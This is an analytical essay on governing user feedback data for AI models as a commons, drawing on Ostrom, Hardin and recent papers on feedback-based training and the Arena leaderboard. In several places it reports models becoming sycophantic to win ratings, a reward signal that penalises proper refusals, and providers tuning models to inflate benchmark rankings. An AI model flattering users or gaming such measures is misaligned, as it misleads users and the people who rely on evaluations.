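# Governing user feedback data as a common-pool resource

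## How user feedback trains a model, and what commons theory says

User feedback data is the record of how people react to an AI model while they use it: the ratings they give, the corrections they type, the answer they pick when shown two, and often whole conversations. The company or public body that runs the model (the provider) collects this deployment feedback and can train the model on it. A chatbot usually runs on a shared model, a single set of trained weights that serves many users. When a provider adjusts those weights because some people disliked an answer, the answers also change for people who never complained. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, all starting from the same default personality.

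Villages have shared forests, fishing grounds and irrigation water for centuries under rules their users made, and some researchers think communities could govern parts of AI in a similar way. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, argues for governing training data, model weights and computing power this way instead of leaving them to private owners or a state regulator. Extending the idea to feedback from a deployed model's users raises the question of who should decide which reactions shape the model.

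### What the provider collects

In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), a user asks whether water is wet and wants YES or NO as the answer. The model replies yes and adds that water is wet. The user writes back, "I said YES or NO only." Somebody makes at least five decisions before that complaint changes the model people use: what to collect, what to discard, how much weight to give each signal, how to train on it, and whether to release the result.

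The complaint is an implicit signal, a reaction that the provider infers from what a contributor does. (A contributor is anyone whose use of the model produces feedback data.) Rephrasing a question and leaving are also implicit signals. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, tracks whether the code its model writes is still in the user's project later and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Mouse movements and gaze are fainter signals. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded both for 59 paid online workers over 1,336 questions, using the workers' webcams to track where they looked on the screen. Adding these data raised a model's accuracy in predicting the workers' preferences from 55% to 64%.

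An explicit signal is one the user gives on purpose. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers to the same question and asks the user to click the better one, a feature that Cai and Li (2025) take as their starting point in *Users as Annotators*. Meta's chatbot lets people press and hold an answer to leave a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), who trained a Meta model on those hearts, call them implicit, but they are explicit by the definition used here because users leave them on purpose. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, often at the friendly end of a chat, and hearts cluster in chats involving companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

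Han and colleagues chose hearts as the reaction the model would learn from partly because of a business measure, whether customers come back. They compared hearts with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by checking how each correlated with people still using the chatbot in their second week. A first-day share of hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% better odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up, while a similar rise in thumbs-down was associated with 7% worse odds. They also wanted a signal that was plentiful enough and easy to read as good or bad, and they concede that the choice often begins with "vibes".

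Tests on live users provide a third kind of evidence. In an A/B test, the provider randomly assigns people to different versions of a model and compares the groups using the other two kinds of evidence, such as how often each group leaves hearts or how much it uses the product. Unlike a thumbs-down, which applies to one answer, the result applies to a whole version of the model.

### What the provider discards

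Raw logs contain much that a shared model should not learn. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) uses one language model to find feedback in conversations and sort it into five types: rephrasing, a complaint that includes the correction, a complaint without one, a request for clarification, and praise. The researchers dropped the praise because they wanted to improve bad answers. In a sample of the rest, they found feedback that was useful for answering one user but a poor lesson for answering others, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They therefore had a second model judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to all future users who ask the same question.

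The complaint about the wet water would presumably pass, since most people who ask for one word want one word. Plenty of feedback is less clear-cut. In this set-up, a language model classifies feedback as a personal taste or a general lesson, following a prompt the researchers wrote.

Cai and Li filter users rather than messages. Users have no reason to click carefully when choosing between two answers, and nobody can check millions of private questions. Cai and Li therefore draw the two answers from different models, one known to be better. Suppose attentive users choose the better model's answer about 70% of the time. Users who click at random will choose it half the time, so a long enough record of clicks gives an estimate of how attentive each user is. Only labels from users above a chosen level of attentiveness go into training. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the better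 model's average advantage is the same for all users. A careful user with unusual needs could therefore look careless, and Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their questions into account where the assumption fails.

Han and colleagues noticed that people seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a proper one, so a system trained on hearts learns to score refusals lower. They tried removing such cases with a safety classifier but saw little gain, so they decided to leave the data largely unfiltered, including hostile examples. They relied on a separate safety score to counteract the bias against refusals.

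### From reactions to a score

Feedback that passes the filter must also be in a form that training can use. The most common form is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, with the better answer marked. A click in comparison mode produces a pair directly. A correction can also produce one if the provider pairs the original answer with an improved version, for example by marking "YES" as better than the original "YES, water is wet".

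From many such pairs the provider trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out the standard assumption, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952:

P(y preferred to y′, given x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two answers, and r is the score. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the score gap t into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for the first answer gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

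The formula takes the prompt and the answer as inputs, but not the person judging them. If 70% of contributors prefer the first of two answers and 30% prefer the second, the best-fitting scores put the first ahead by about 0.85, and training then favours it for both groups. Cai and Li interpret the probability as the share of the whole population that prefers one answer. The approach also requires preferences that fit on a single scale. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce these preferences.

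Training a model on users' heart reactions doesn't require pairs of answers. Han and colleagues built a dataset of one million answers, each marked as having received a heart or not, and trained a model to predict the chance of one. Because hearts are rare, they selected the examples so that one in ten had a heart, a hundred times the natural rate.

### Weighting and preference tuning

Providers rarely train a model on a single reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what ChatGPT's reward signals assess: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written specification, and whether users like them. OpenAI explains that the mix of signals and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

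Han and colleagues published the weights they gave each score in three otherwise identical training runs. Helpfulness, as judged by paid annotators, had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every run, while the heart score had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At 0.1, hearts from live users rose 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell 4%. At 0.3, hearts rose 28% and helpfulness fell 16%. Han and colleagues judged that 0.1 struck the healthier balance, but someone who cared more about hearts could have chosen 0.3 from the same figures.

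Next, preference tuning makes a model more likely to give answers that people rated well and less likely to give those they rated badly. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty grows as the model moves away from its starting point, to keep it from losing what else it has learned. Developers also choose how strong to make that penalty and how long to train. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places preference tuning among three methods that turn a raw language model into a usable product. One of the others teaches the model to follow instructions, and the other rewards it for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics.

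Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, need no reward model and train the model directly on the preference pairs. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a method that doesn't need pairs either. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each word in its original answer. After the complaint about YES or NO, the surplus words should become less likely, and training lowers their probability in future answers, before any complaint. They applied this to 14,000 logged conversations, which gave about 50,000 exchanges. One of the four models they trained, Qwen3-8B, went from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions and improved on the other tests too. The smallest improved on instructions but lost about a point on harder mathematics and coding questions. The gains are modest, but nobody had to label any data, because the users'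 follow-up messages provided the training material.

### Release

The tuned model is still only a candidate for release. OpenAI describes putting it through automated evaluations, safety checks, hands-on trials by experienced staff, and then a small A/B test that measures thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. People at the company weigh the results and decide whether to release the model. They do not always decide well, and in April 2025 they released a GPT‑4o update that they withdrew within days. Meta's researchers found that they could forecast part of the live result. Over ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average heart score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts. The researchers recommend using this score, alongside other checks, to block versions that users would like less.

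Such decisions can depend on small differences. Hearts at Meta rose 28%, from 100 to 128 in every 100,000 messages, and it took a million prompts in each group to measure the rise with any confidence.

Providers also differ in how often they make this decision. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o in roughly its first year. Cursor can gather reactions to the current version, compute new weights, run its tests and release a new shared version about every five hours. Jackson and colleagues report that in one A/B comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Updating this often leaves little time to deliberate over a single update, so the important choices are in the design of the process.

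### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

The theory of the commons began with "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), in which the ecologist Garrett Hardin asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. Suppose ten herders share it, an extra animal is worth 100 to its owner, and its grazing does 150 worth of damage, which falls on all ten equally. The owner gains 100 and bears 15 of the damage, so he is 85 better off, but the group is 50 worse off. Every herder has the same reason to keep adding animals, and they do so until the grass is gone. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." His main worry was population growth, but readers applied the argument to fisheries, forests and water, and many concluded that only private ownership or government control could save a shared resource.

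Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who received the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics, answered Hardin in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Hardin's arithmetic holds for the situation he described, open access, where anyone may use the resource and no rule limits how much they take. But in most of the shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that Ostrom examined, a defined community used the resource under rules its members had helped to make. In the literature, a commons is a resource governed in this way. Hardin later said he should have written of the "unregulated" commons.

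A resource is common-pool when it is difficult to exclude people from it and one person's use leaves less for others. Depending on the rules that govern it, such a resource may be open access or a commons. Whether feedback data is a common-pool resource is a separate question. Users of a common-pool resource face two tasks, appropriation (taking units such as fish or water) and provision (creating or maintaining the resource).

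Ostrom had to explain how the herders could get out of the trap. Making rules takes time and effort, and good rules benefit everyone, including those who did nothing to bring them about. So each user has a reason to leave making and enforcing the rules to others. The theory that predicts people will fail at the first problem implies that they will fail at these as well, yet in many places they did not. In a chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom reviewed the field studies and reported that some users, though by no means all, put considerable effort into working out rules, follow them as long as they believe most others do, watch one another, and punish offenders even when this requires personal sacrifice.

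### The eight design principles

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that made some of these arrangements last. Her group read more than 500 case studies and coded 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems in detail. They found 27 different rules about who could enter and 112 about who could take what, but none was reliably associated with success. So she looked instead for broader features that long-lived institutions shared and failed ones lacked, and identified eight.

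1. Clear boundaries: people know where the resource ends and who has the right to take from it.
2. Benefits in proportion to costs: what users may take suits local conditions and reflects the labour, materials or money they put in.
3. Collective choice: most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring: those who check the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to them.
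5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and rise with repeated or more serious violations.
6. Conflict resolution: users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Recognition of the right to organise: outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Nested enterprises: in larger systems, small local bodies work inside bigger ones that handle what the small ones share.

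The first five principles support one another. People will limit their own use if they expect others to do the same, and they can expect that when they know who belongs to the group, find the rules fair, helped make them, and see that somebody is checking. The mild first penalty puzzled Ostrom, who had studied policing for fifteen years and knew the economists' argument that a punishment should outweigh the gain from the offence. She came to think that the penalty works mostly by showing the offender and everyone else that cheating gets noticed.

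Garrido-Merchán restates the list for AI. Boundaries define what is in the pool (a body of text or a set of weights) and who belongs to the community that governs it. Monitoring means being able to audit where data came from and how a model behaves. He sees collective choice as the principle that most sharply separates a commons from a firm, whose owners set the rules, and from a regulator, whose rules come from statute.

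Ostrom drew the eight principles from comparing cases and warned against using them as blueprints. She did not suppose that the fishers and farmers had them in mind. In her chapter for Ingram and Hong, she reported Michael Cox's review of 33 papers that had tested the principles on other cases. Twenty-four supported them strongly or moderately, four were neutral and five went against them. Cox and two colleagues later extended the review to more than a hundred studies, about two-thirds of which supported the principles, and Ostrom adopted their refinements to three of the eight. The principle of clear boundaries had been a particular problem. African herders often keep flexible boundaries, with a home territory for ordinary years and agreed access to a neighbour's land in a drought, and some aid projects drew clear boundaries on paper that the users could not defend.

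The principles explain why an institution lasts once it exists, but they don't predict whether users will organise in the first place. In Ostrom's account, that depends on factors such as the size of the group, how much its members rely on the resource, and whether anyone is willing to lead.

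## Does feedback data meet the definition of a common-pool resource?

Ostrom's evidence comes from fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. The case for putting deployment feedback in the same category is a short argument:

1. It is costly to exclude people from feedback data.
2. One party's use of the data leaves less for others.
3. Feedback data is therefore a common-pool resource.

Feedback data is a common-pool resource only if it is hard to keep others from using it and one party's use leaves less for others. Most feedback seems at first to meet neither condition. A provider keeps its logs on machines it controls and can refuse to show them to anyone. If it gives another company a copy, it still has the original.

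### Where data sits in the table of goods

As Purtova and van Maanen recount in *Thinking of data as an economic good* (2022), economists once sorted goods into two kinds, private and public. An apple is a private good because its owner can keep it from others and nobody else can eat it afterwards. National defence is a public good because it protects every resident, including those who paid nothing towards it, and protecting one resident leaves no less protection for the others. Many goods fitted neither description, so economists came to treat excludability and subtractability as separate properties, each a matter of degree. Excludability is how easily an owner can keep people from using a good. Subtractability, or rivalry, is how much one person's use reduces what remains for others. Combining the two properties gives four types of goods.

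| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves about as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Excluding people is costly** | Common-pool resources (fisheries, forests) | Public goods (national defence, street lighting) |
| **Excluding people is cheap** | Private goods (an apple) | Club goods (a toll road, a golf club) |

Economists use the table to work out how a society can get enough of each good. People can use street lighting without paying for it, so too few would pay voluntarily, and states usually fund it through taxes. The owner of a toll road can charge drivers at the gate, and the main problem is crowding.

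Purtova and van Maanen found that almost all economists who write about data classify it as a club good. A second company can use a dataset without depleting it or congesting it like a road, and the holder can exclude others through encryption or legal restrictions. Companies generally have to pay for access to data about Facebook's users, for example. Data on an unprotected website is a public good because anyone can scrape it, but it becomes a club good if the owner puts up a barrier. By this classification, a provider's feedback logs are a club good, often accessible only to the provider.

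### What could run out?

Calling feedback a common-pool resource does not specify whether the resource is the raw logs, the usable signal in them, or the behaviour of the shared model.

Raw logs are the weakest candidate for a common-pool resource because using them does not deplete them. A provider can train on the same complaint a thousand times without changing the record. Sharing the logs does reduce the holder's lead over its competitors, which is one reason Google does not volunteer its search data to rival search engines. Priscilla Regan, who argued in 2002 that personal information is a common-pool resource, counted this as a form of depletion because information may lose value to one user when another uses it. But a secret recipe also loses value to its owner when a competitor learns it, even though the recipe still works as well as before.

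The usable signal is the information in the logs about which answers serve people well. It can shrink even if every record survives. Regan also argued that people who distrust the trade in their personal information will withdraw from it, leaving the records incomplete, inaccurate or out of date. Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz argued in 2021 that surveillance technology had made data subtractable, and they counted the harm that data use does to individuals and society as part of the subtraction.

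Purtova and van Maanen argue that when companies use data in ways that damage privacy or trust, this does not by itself show that the data has deteriorated. They found no convincing evidence in this literature that such practices make the data worse. They also point out that when large companies capture data and outsiders can no longer find it, the companies have excluded them, as is possible with a club good.

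That objection seems right about harm in general, but using feedback can degrade it more directly. A provider trains the model on people's reactions, and the next reactions are to the changed model. If the model learns to collect hearts without giving better help, a heart becomes weaker evidence that an answer was helpful. How far this happens in practice is an empirical question, but it is at least a case where the provider's use of feedback depletes the information that later feedback contains.

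Even so, it would establish only the second premise, that use depletes the resource. If a signal wears out with use but one company can keep others out of the logs that contain it, the signal is a private good, like the apple. It is a common-pool resource only if excluding others is also difficult.

Feedback data is a common-pool resource in one sense. A provider can easily keep other companies from reading its logs, but it has more trouble keeping careless or hostile contributors from adding to them, because anyone with an account can click thumbs up or thumbs down. These contributors are more like people who dump rubbish in a lake than people who overfish it. The provider can filter out their feedback, as Cai and Li do, but a filter may also remove useful feedback. Even so, the provider needs nobody's agreement to exclude them.

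Most people care about the behaviour of the shared model, which fits the definition poorly. One person's conversation doesn't change the model's manner or accuracy for the next person, and the provider can exclude people by closing their accounts. (Computing power is different, since a chip busy with one request can't serve another, but the provider meters it.) The model's behaviour is therefore a club good, and all members get the same version. Similarly, members of a swimming club who want the pool warmer can get their way only at the expense of those who want it cooler, even though swimming doesn't use up the water. Conflicts between users' preferences about a chatbot are mostly of this kind.

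Training can also make a model worse for nearly everyone, but users are a poor match for Hardin's herders. A herder decides to add another animal to the pasture and collects the profit. A user who rewards a flattering answer has a negligible effect on a model with hundreds of millions of users, and the provider decides how much weight, if any, to give that feedback.

### Scarce upkeep and the knowledge commons

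In their study of scholarly knowledge as a shared resource, Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom answered the objection that copying takes nothing away. They divided knowledge into ideas, the artefacts that carry them (books, articles, files) and the facilities that store the artefacts (libraries, archives, the internet). Any number of people can use an idea at once, but a printed book serves one reader at a time and wears out, and a library decays without maintenance. Garrido-Merchán applies their later version of the argument to AI. Copying a dataset does not diminish it, but the people who clean, document and host it, defend its licence and track where it came from have limited time.

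The division into ideas, artefacts and facilities also applies to feedback. One idea is that people who ask for a one-word answer usually want just one word. The artefact is the logged complaint, and the facility is the servers, filters and staff that turn complaints into training data. Staff time is limited, so a week spent checking conversations about cooking can't be spent on conversations about medicine.

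Maintaining feedback data takes scarce labour, but that doesn't make the data subtractable. National defence also takes scarce labour, and it is still the textbook public good. Subtractability concerns how use affects a good, whereas an uncurated dataset gets worse even if nobody uses it. Scarce upkeep therefore creates a provision problem. It is evidence of overuse, which is an appropriation problem, only where use adds to the work, for instance when heavy downloading strains a volunteer's server.

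Garrido-Merchán uses a broader test than the traditional definition, counting a resource as subtractable if uncontrolled use or insufficient upkeep degrades it. He applies this test to five layers of AI: data, computing power, models, energy, and knowledge and evaluation, which includes benchmarks and documentation. Almost anything degrades without upkeep, so that part of the test excludes very little.

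His case is stronger for some layers than for others. Computing power and energy are clearly subtractable. The argument about models is much weaker. He accepts that any number of people can use released weights, and attributes their subtractability to the developer's choice of how to release them. But withholding weights excludes people without using anything up. The case for evaluation is more promising, because use can damage a benchmark for everyone who relies on it. A benchmark loses its value when its questions get into training data, since a high score may then reflect familiarity with the questions.

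### One company's private logs

Private feedback logs don't meet the definition because the company that holds them can keep everyone else out. The company can still ruin them by training so heavily on one kind of reaction that the reaction is no longer very informative, but its incentives differ from those in a tragedy of the commons.

If one person owned the whole pasture in Hardin's example, an extra animal would still bring in 100, but the owner would bear all 150 of the damage instead of 15, and so would have a good reason not to add it. A provider that spoils its own feedback likewise bears the loss to its training data. It may spoil the feedback anyway, because its staff misjudge the effect or care more about this quarter's usage figures than next year's model. Hardin's herders, by contrast, can destroy the grass even when they are patient and well informed, because no one of them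 can save it by holding back.

The remedy differs too. OpenAI withdrew its faulty GPT‑4o update without needing any other company's agreement, whereas a herder who wants to restore a shared pasture has to persuade the other herders to cooperate.

The provider's choices may also harm users, and the provider may not bear the full loss. Like people downstream of a factory that pollutes a river, users then have a legitimate complaint, which may justify regulation, compensation or a say in how the provider operates. But being harmed doesn't mean that they draw on the feedback data alongside the provider. Rules that help people sharing a resource restrain one another have no obvious application when only the provider draws on it.

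### An openly published set of conversations

Some feedback is open to everyone. Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, lets anyone type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its organisers use the votes to rank the models. The *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which dates from when the site was called LMArena, records that the organisers had shared user preference data and one million user prompts with researchers.

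A published dataset is a public good, because nobody can take back the copies people have downloaded, and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. The main difficulty is supply, since somebody has to collect conversations, remove personal details and publish new sets, and people can benefit without helping.

Published datasets also become outdated. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Russian prompts rose from 1% of the site's total in April 2023 to 15.7% by December 2024. A developer would learn little about Russian speakers from data collected in April 2023, no matter how few people had used it.

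Developers can train on the set without using it up as training material, but doing so can use it up as a test. If they train on the published prompts, good performance on those prompts no longer shows that a model will do well on new questions. The same records can therefore be a public good when used for training and something close to a common-pool resource when used for testing.

### A public voting site

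The live site, now called Arena, is a better candidate than either of these, because many competing companies draw on votes that the public supplies for free. Singh and colleagues combined records of two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data, OpenAI 20.4%, and 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, 29.7% between them. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.

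Arena disputed the account and put the share of open models at 40.9%, against a figure of about 9% that it attributed to the researchers. Most of this disagreement is about labels, because the 9% covers only models that Singh and colleagues classed as fully open-source. Adding the open-weight models brings their total to 38.6%, close to Arena's.

The shares are unequal for several reasons. Arena chooses which models to compare. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Providers could also enter unreleased versions under false names. Meta had 27 on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Cohere's share of the prompts collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one such version to three. A provider that runs its own model also sees every prompt the site sends to it,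 whereas developers who rely on another company to host their model could ask Arena for only 20% of the data involving it. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often because users prefer them, and that any provider may test as many versions as the site has room for.

At least two things on the site could run out. One is voters' attention. When someone votes on two versions of a Meta model, that vote can't go to a university's model. Singh and colleagues also treated attention as scarce. When they tested whether identical copies of a model would get different scores, they entered only two copies to limit how much of the voters' time they used. But Arena decides who gets this attention. Because it is scarce and Arena controls access to it, it is a private good, and complaints about its distribution are about how Arena allocates it.

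The other is the ranking's value as a measure. To test how Arena data affects a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only how much of the training data came from the site. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and used GPT‑4o to judge its answers against those of a Meta model of similar size.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
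|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The data more than doubled the win rate on questions like Arena's but did not improve performance on general knowledge. The data also helps because people repeat prompts. Of the prompts the researchers saw in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, so a company that holds one month's prompts already has part of the following month's test.

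This has the structure of Hardin's pasture. A company that tunes its model to the site raises its own ranking. If the ranking comes to measure familiarity with Arena more than quality, every company and every reader who relies on it is worse off. A company that doesn't tune its model is still harmed when others do. Exclusion is also harder here. Arena can refuse to test a model, but it can't test one without sending it prompts, and it can't easily check what the provider later does with them.

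Arena objects that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes, and so provides no evidence about the live site. Singh and colleagues answer that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with the human ranking. However, that correlation applies to models in general and might not hold for models deliberately tuned to score well. The experiment makes depletion of the ranking plausible but does not measure it.

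People also disagree about the more basic question of whether tuning to the votes is bad. *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) reports the organisers' view that access to the data is good because it helps providers serve the preferences of millions of people. If they are right, a company that climbs the ranking has made a better product and used up nothing. The flat MMLU scores don't settle this, since people may want things from a chatbot that a multiple-choice exam can't measure.

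Dominguez-Olmedo proposes releasing all the data, which would turn the votes into a public good and remove the largest companies' advantage. But this would not protect the ranking from overuse, and would probably speed up the overuse by letting everyone tune their models to the same prompts.

In September 2025, Arena began selling companies detailed analyses of how their models perform with its users, and by June 2026 the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Arena counts more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Under the April 2026 rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena publishes portions of its data from time to time and gives conversation data to providers that test unreleased models. Because Arena controls access to most of the records, they are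 a club good. Only the accuracy of the ranking comes close to the common-pool definition, and it is a property of the whole arrangement of voters, prompts and companies rather than of any one record.

### A common-pool resource is not yet a commons

Whether feedback data is a common-pool resource is a separate question from whether people should govern it as a commons. The oceans are a common-pool resource, yet states govern them largely through treaties. People can also collectively govern a resource that never runs out, such as knowledge. The legal scholars Brett Frischmann, Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg treat collective governance as what makes a resource a commons. Garrido-Merchán similarly defines a commons by whether a community holds the decision rights, and treats rivalry as affecting how hard the arrangement is to sustain. By that definition, a provider could turn its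 private logs into a commons by giving those rights to its users, without changing the data.

Purtova and van Maanen identify a problem with the wider definition. In Ostrom's work, the nature of the resource was a reason for collective rules, since without them the fish, for example, would disappear. If any collectively run resource counts as a commons, calling it a commons is no longer a reason to run it collectively. They also object to the whole table of goods, because economists built it to secure a sufficient supply of something. Applied to data, it yields advice on getting more or better data, but someone who worries that a chatbot flatters its users may not want more data.

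Their alternative is to decide first what needs protecting and then ask what part data plays in it. Data can be a club good and also part of a larger common-pool resource. Arena's votes and its ranking fit this description well. This approach is looser than Ostrom's, because the larger resource may be privacy, innovation or "community values", and people will disagree about which of these matters and whether it is being depleted.

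Fia and van Maanen (2025), in *Through thick and thin*, ask instead who the community would be. They define a data commons as a community that governs both itself and the data it produces in a sustainable way. Communities range from thick ones, whose members have many lasting ties and depend on one another, to thin ones, which are built on contracts and are easy to leave. Māori groups that seek control over data about their own people are near the thick end, and whether they gain that control can matter to their survival as a people. ChatGPT's users are nearer the thin end, since they are mostly strangers and can leave whenever they like.

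Thin ties among users are a serious obstacle to applying Ostrom's findings to feedback data, though perhaps not a permanent one. Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued in the 1990s that successful commons owed much to community, which they defined as shared beliefs, stable membership, direct dealings and an expectation of meeting again. They doubted whether features such as monitoring explained this success or only described it. Ostrom agreed that community was important but thought that the resource itself, economic conditions and outside governments also mattered, and that a community could develop after a government had helped people to organise.

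Fia and van Maanen warn against "community-washing", which means crediting a group with trust or solidarity it lacks. Their example is Sidewalk Toronto, a planned smart-city district whose data scheme assumed that the city's different communities shared the same interests. A provider could do something similar by calling its feedback programme a commons while its staff still made every decision. Fia and van Maanen also object to policymakers turning Ostrom's principles into a blueprint for digital projects, because people who are supposed to govern themselves would then be following someone else's plan.

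For most feedback, depletion is therefore a poor argument for giving users a say. A better argument is that every update to a shared model affects all its users. Ostrom's field studies may still help decide how to organise that say, but the people she and her colleagues studied stood to lose their water or their catch if the rules failed, whereas many chatbot users would lose little by switching to a competitor.

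## What feedback is worth and what spoils it

A say in how a provider uses feedback is worth having only if the feedback makes a real difference to the model. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that it does, though the gains depend heavily on which reactions the provider keeps. Users can also give too little feedback, give it carelessly, rate flattering answers too highly or answer dishonestly, and fixing one of these problems may not fix another.

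### Learning from ordinary conversations

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT‑4o to look for feedback in users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. It labelled 26.5% of the messages as new attempts at an earlier request that corrected, clarified or otherwise reacted to the answer, and only 1.25% as praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of users' messages were renewed attempts with feedback.

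They used these conversations to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in two ways. When an answer had disappointed a user, the model rewrote it using the user's follow-up message, and the rewrite and the original became a preference pair. For each request that drew no reaction, the model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model picked the best and worst for that user, based on a short description of the user's tastes that a language model had compiled from earlier conversations.

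To test the results, the researchers held back the last five conversations of 100 users and had OpenAI's o3 model compare each new answer with ChatGPT's original. The untrained Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons, and training on the rewrites raised this to 52.0%. In a control run, the model answered the same requests without seeing the first answer or the user's reaction. Training on those answers instead gave a win rate of 46.3%. So only about 6 points of the 19.5-point gain came from showing the model what had gone wrong. Most of the rest came from training on real requests, which users had also supplied.

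The data needed heavy filtering. The researchers removed low-quality prompts and any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. Without this step, the gain on the same test shrank from more than 20 points to 2.5. A model trained on conversations with 1,268 people also did better than one trained on a similar amount of data from 10 people, so a provider that hears mainly from a few enthusiasts is missing useful feedback, even if they write a lot.

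Jin and colleagues had no public record of people correcting a model's reasoning, so they simulated such corrections. Their simulated users pointed to the faulty step in 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems but didn't say how to fix it. Training on the repaired solutions raised the model's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. Real users would have to find the faulty step themselves, and many couldn't.

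### Corrections that models miss

A stronger model might find its own mistakes and not need users' complaints. The experiments in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* test this. The researchers planted errors in o3's answers to 500 hard questions. In one example, they removed a condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. Two other models then tried to improve each answer, with and without a simulated user's correction.

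Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the planted errors unaided and 96% when given the correction. The correction raised the smaller Qwen3-8B's rate by around 30 points. Telling the models only that they were wrong raised Gemini's rate by about three points and Qwen's by about ten.

The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints from public conversations. Gemini resolved 70% without seeing the complaint and 89% after seeing it, and Qwen went from 26% to 53%. These figures are less reliable than the ones for planted errors because another model judged whether the new answer dealt with the complaint, which favours a model that has read it. The judge's verdicts on real complaints also matched a human's only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

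Gemini had also sorted general lessons from personal tastes before this test, keeping 47.9% of the complaints and rejecting the rest. A human reviewer checked 165 of these decisions, agreed with 86.1%, disagreed with 7.3% and lacked the knowledge to judge the others. That is decent accuracy for a filter, but the filtering also determined for all future users that more than half of the complaints should not count.

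The paper takes its title from a further result. The researchers selected real complaints that Gemini had resolved only with the user's help, then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between the original and corrected answers without seeing the complaint. It chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time, often favoring an answer with better style that still contained the fault. The researchers suggest that users supply information the models don't have, and that earlier studies dismissed feedback as noise because they relied on judges of this kind.

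If so, providers who filter feedback with a reward model, as Jin and colleagues did, may lose corrections that the model can't recognise. Yet without the filter, Jin and colleagues gained almost nothing. In the experiments with planted errors and real complaints, the models revised individual answers without any training. The researchers expect, but did not show, that the benefit will carry over to a trained model.

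### Purchases and complaints in an online shop

An online shop can see whether a customer bought something. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on logs from the shopping assistant of JD.com, a large Chinese retailer. They first rewarded the model for giving a high rank to the product the customer later bought. They then trained it on customers' replies, using a method similar to Kleine Buening and colleagues', in which the reply changes how likely the model is to repeat each word of its answer.

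| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Customer's complaint resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | about 55% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Replies only | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then replies | 42.1% | 60.2% |

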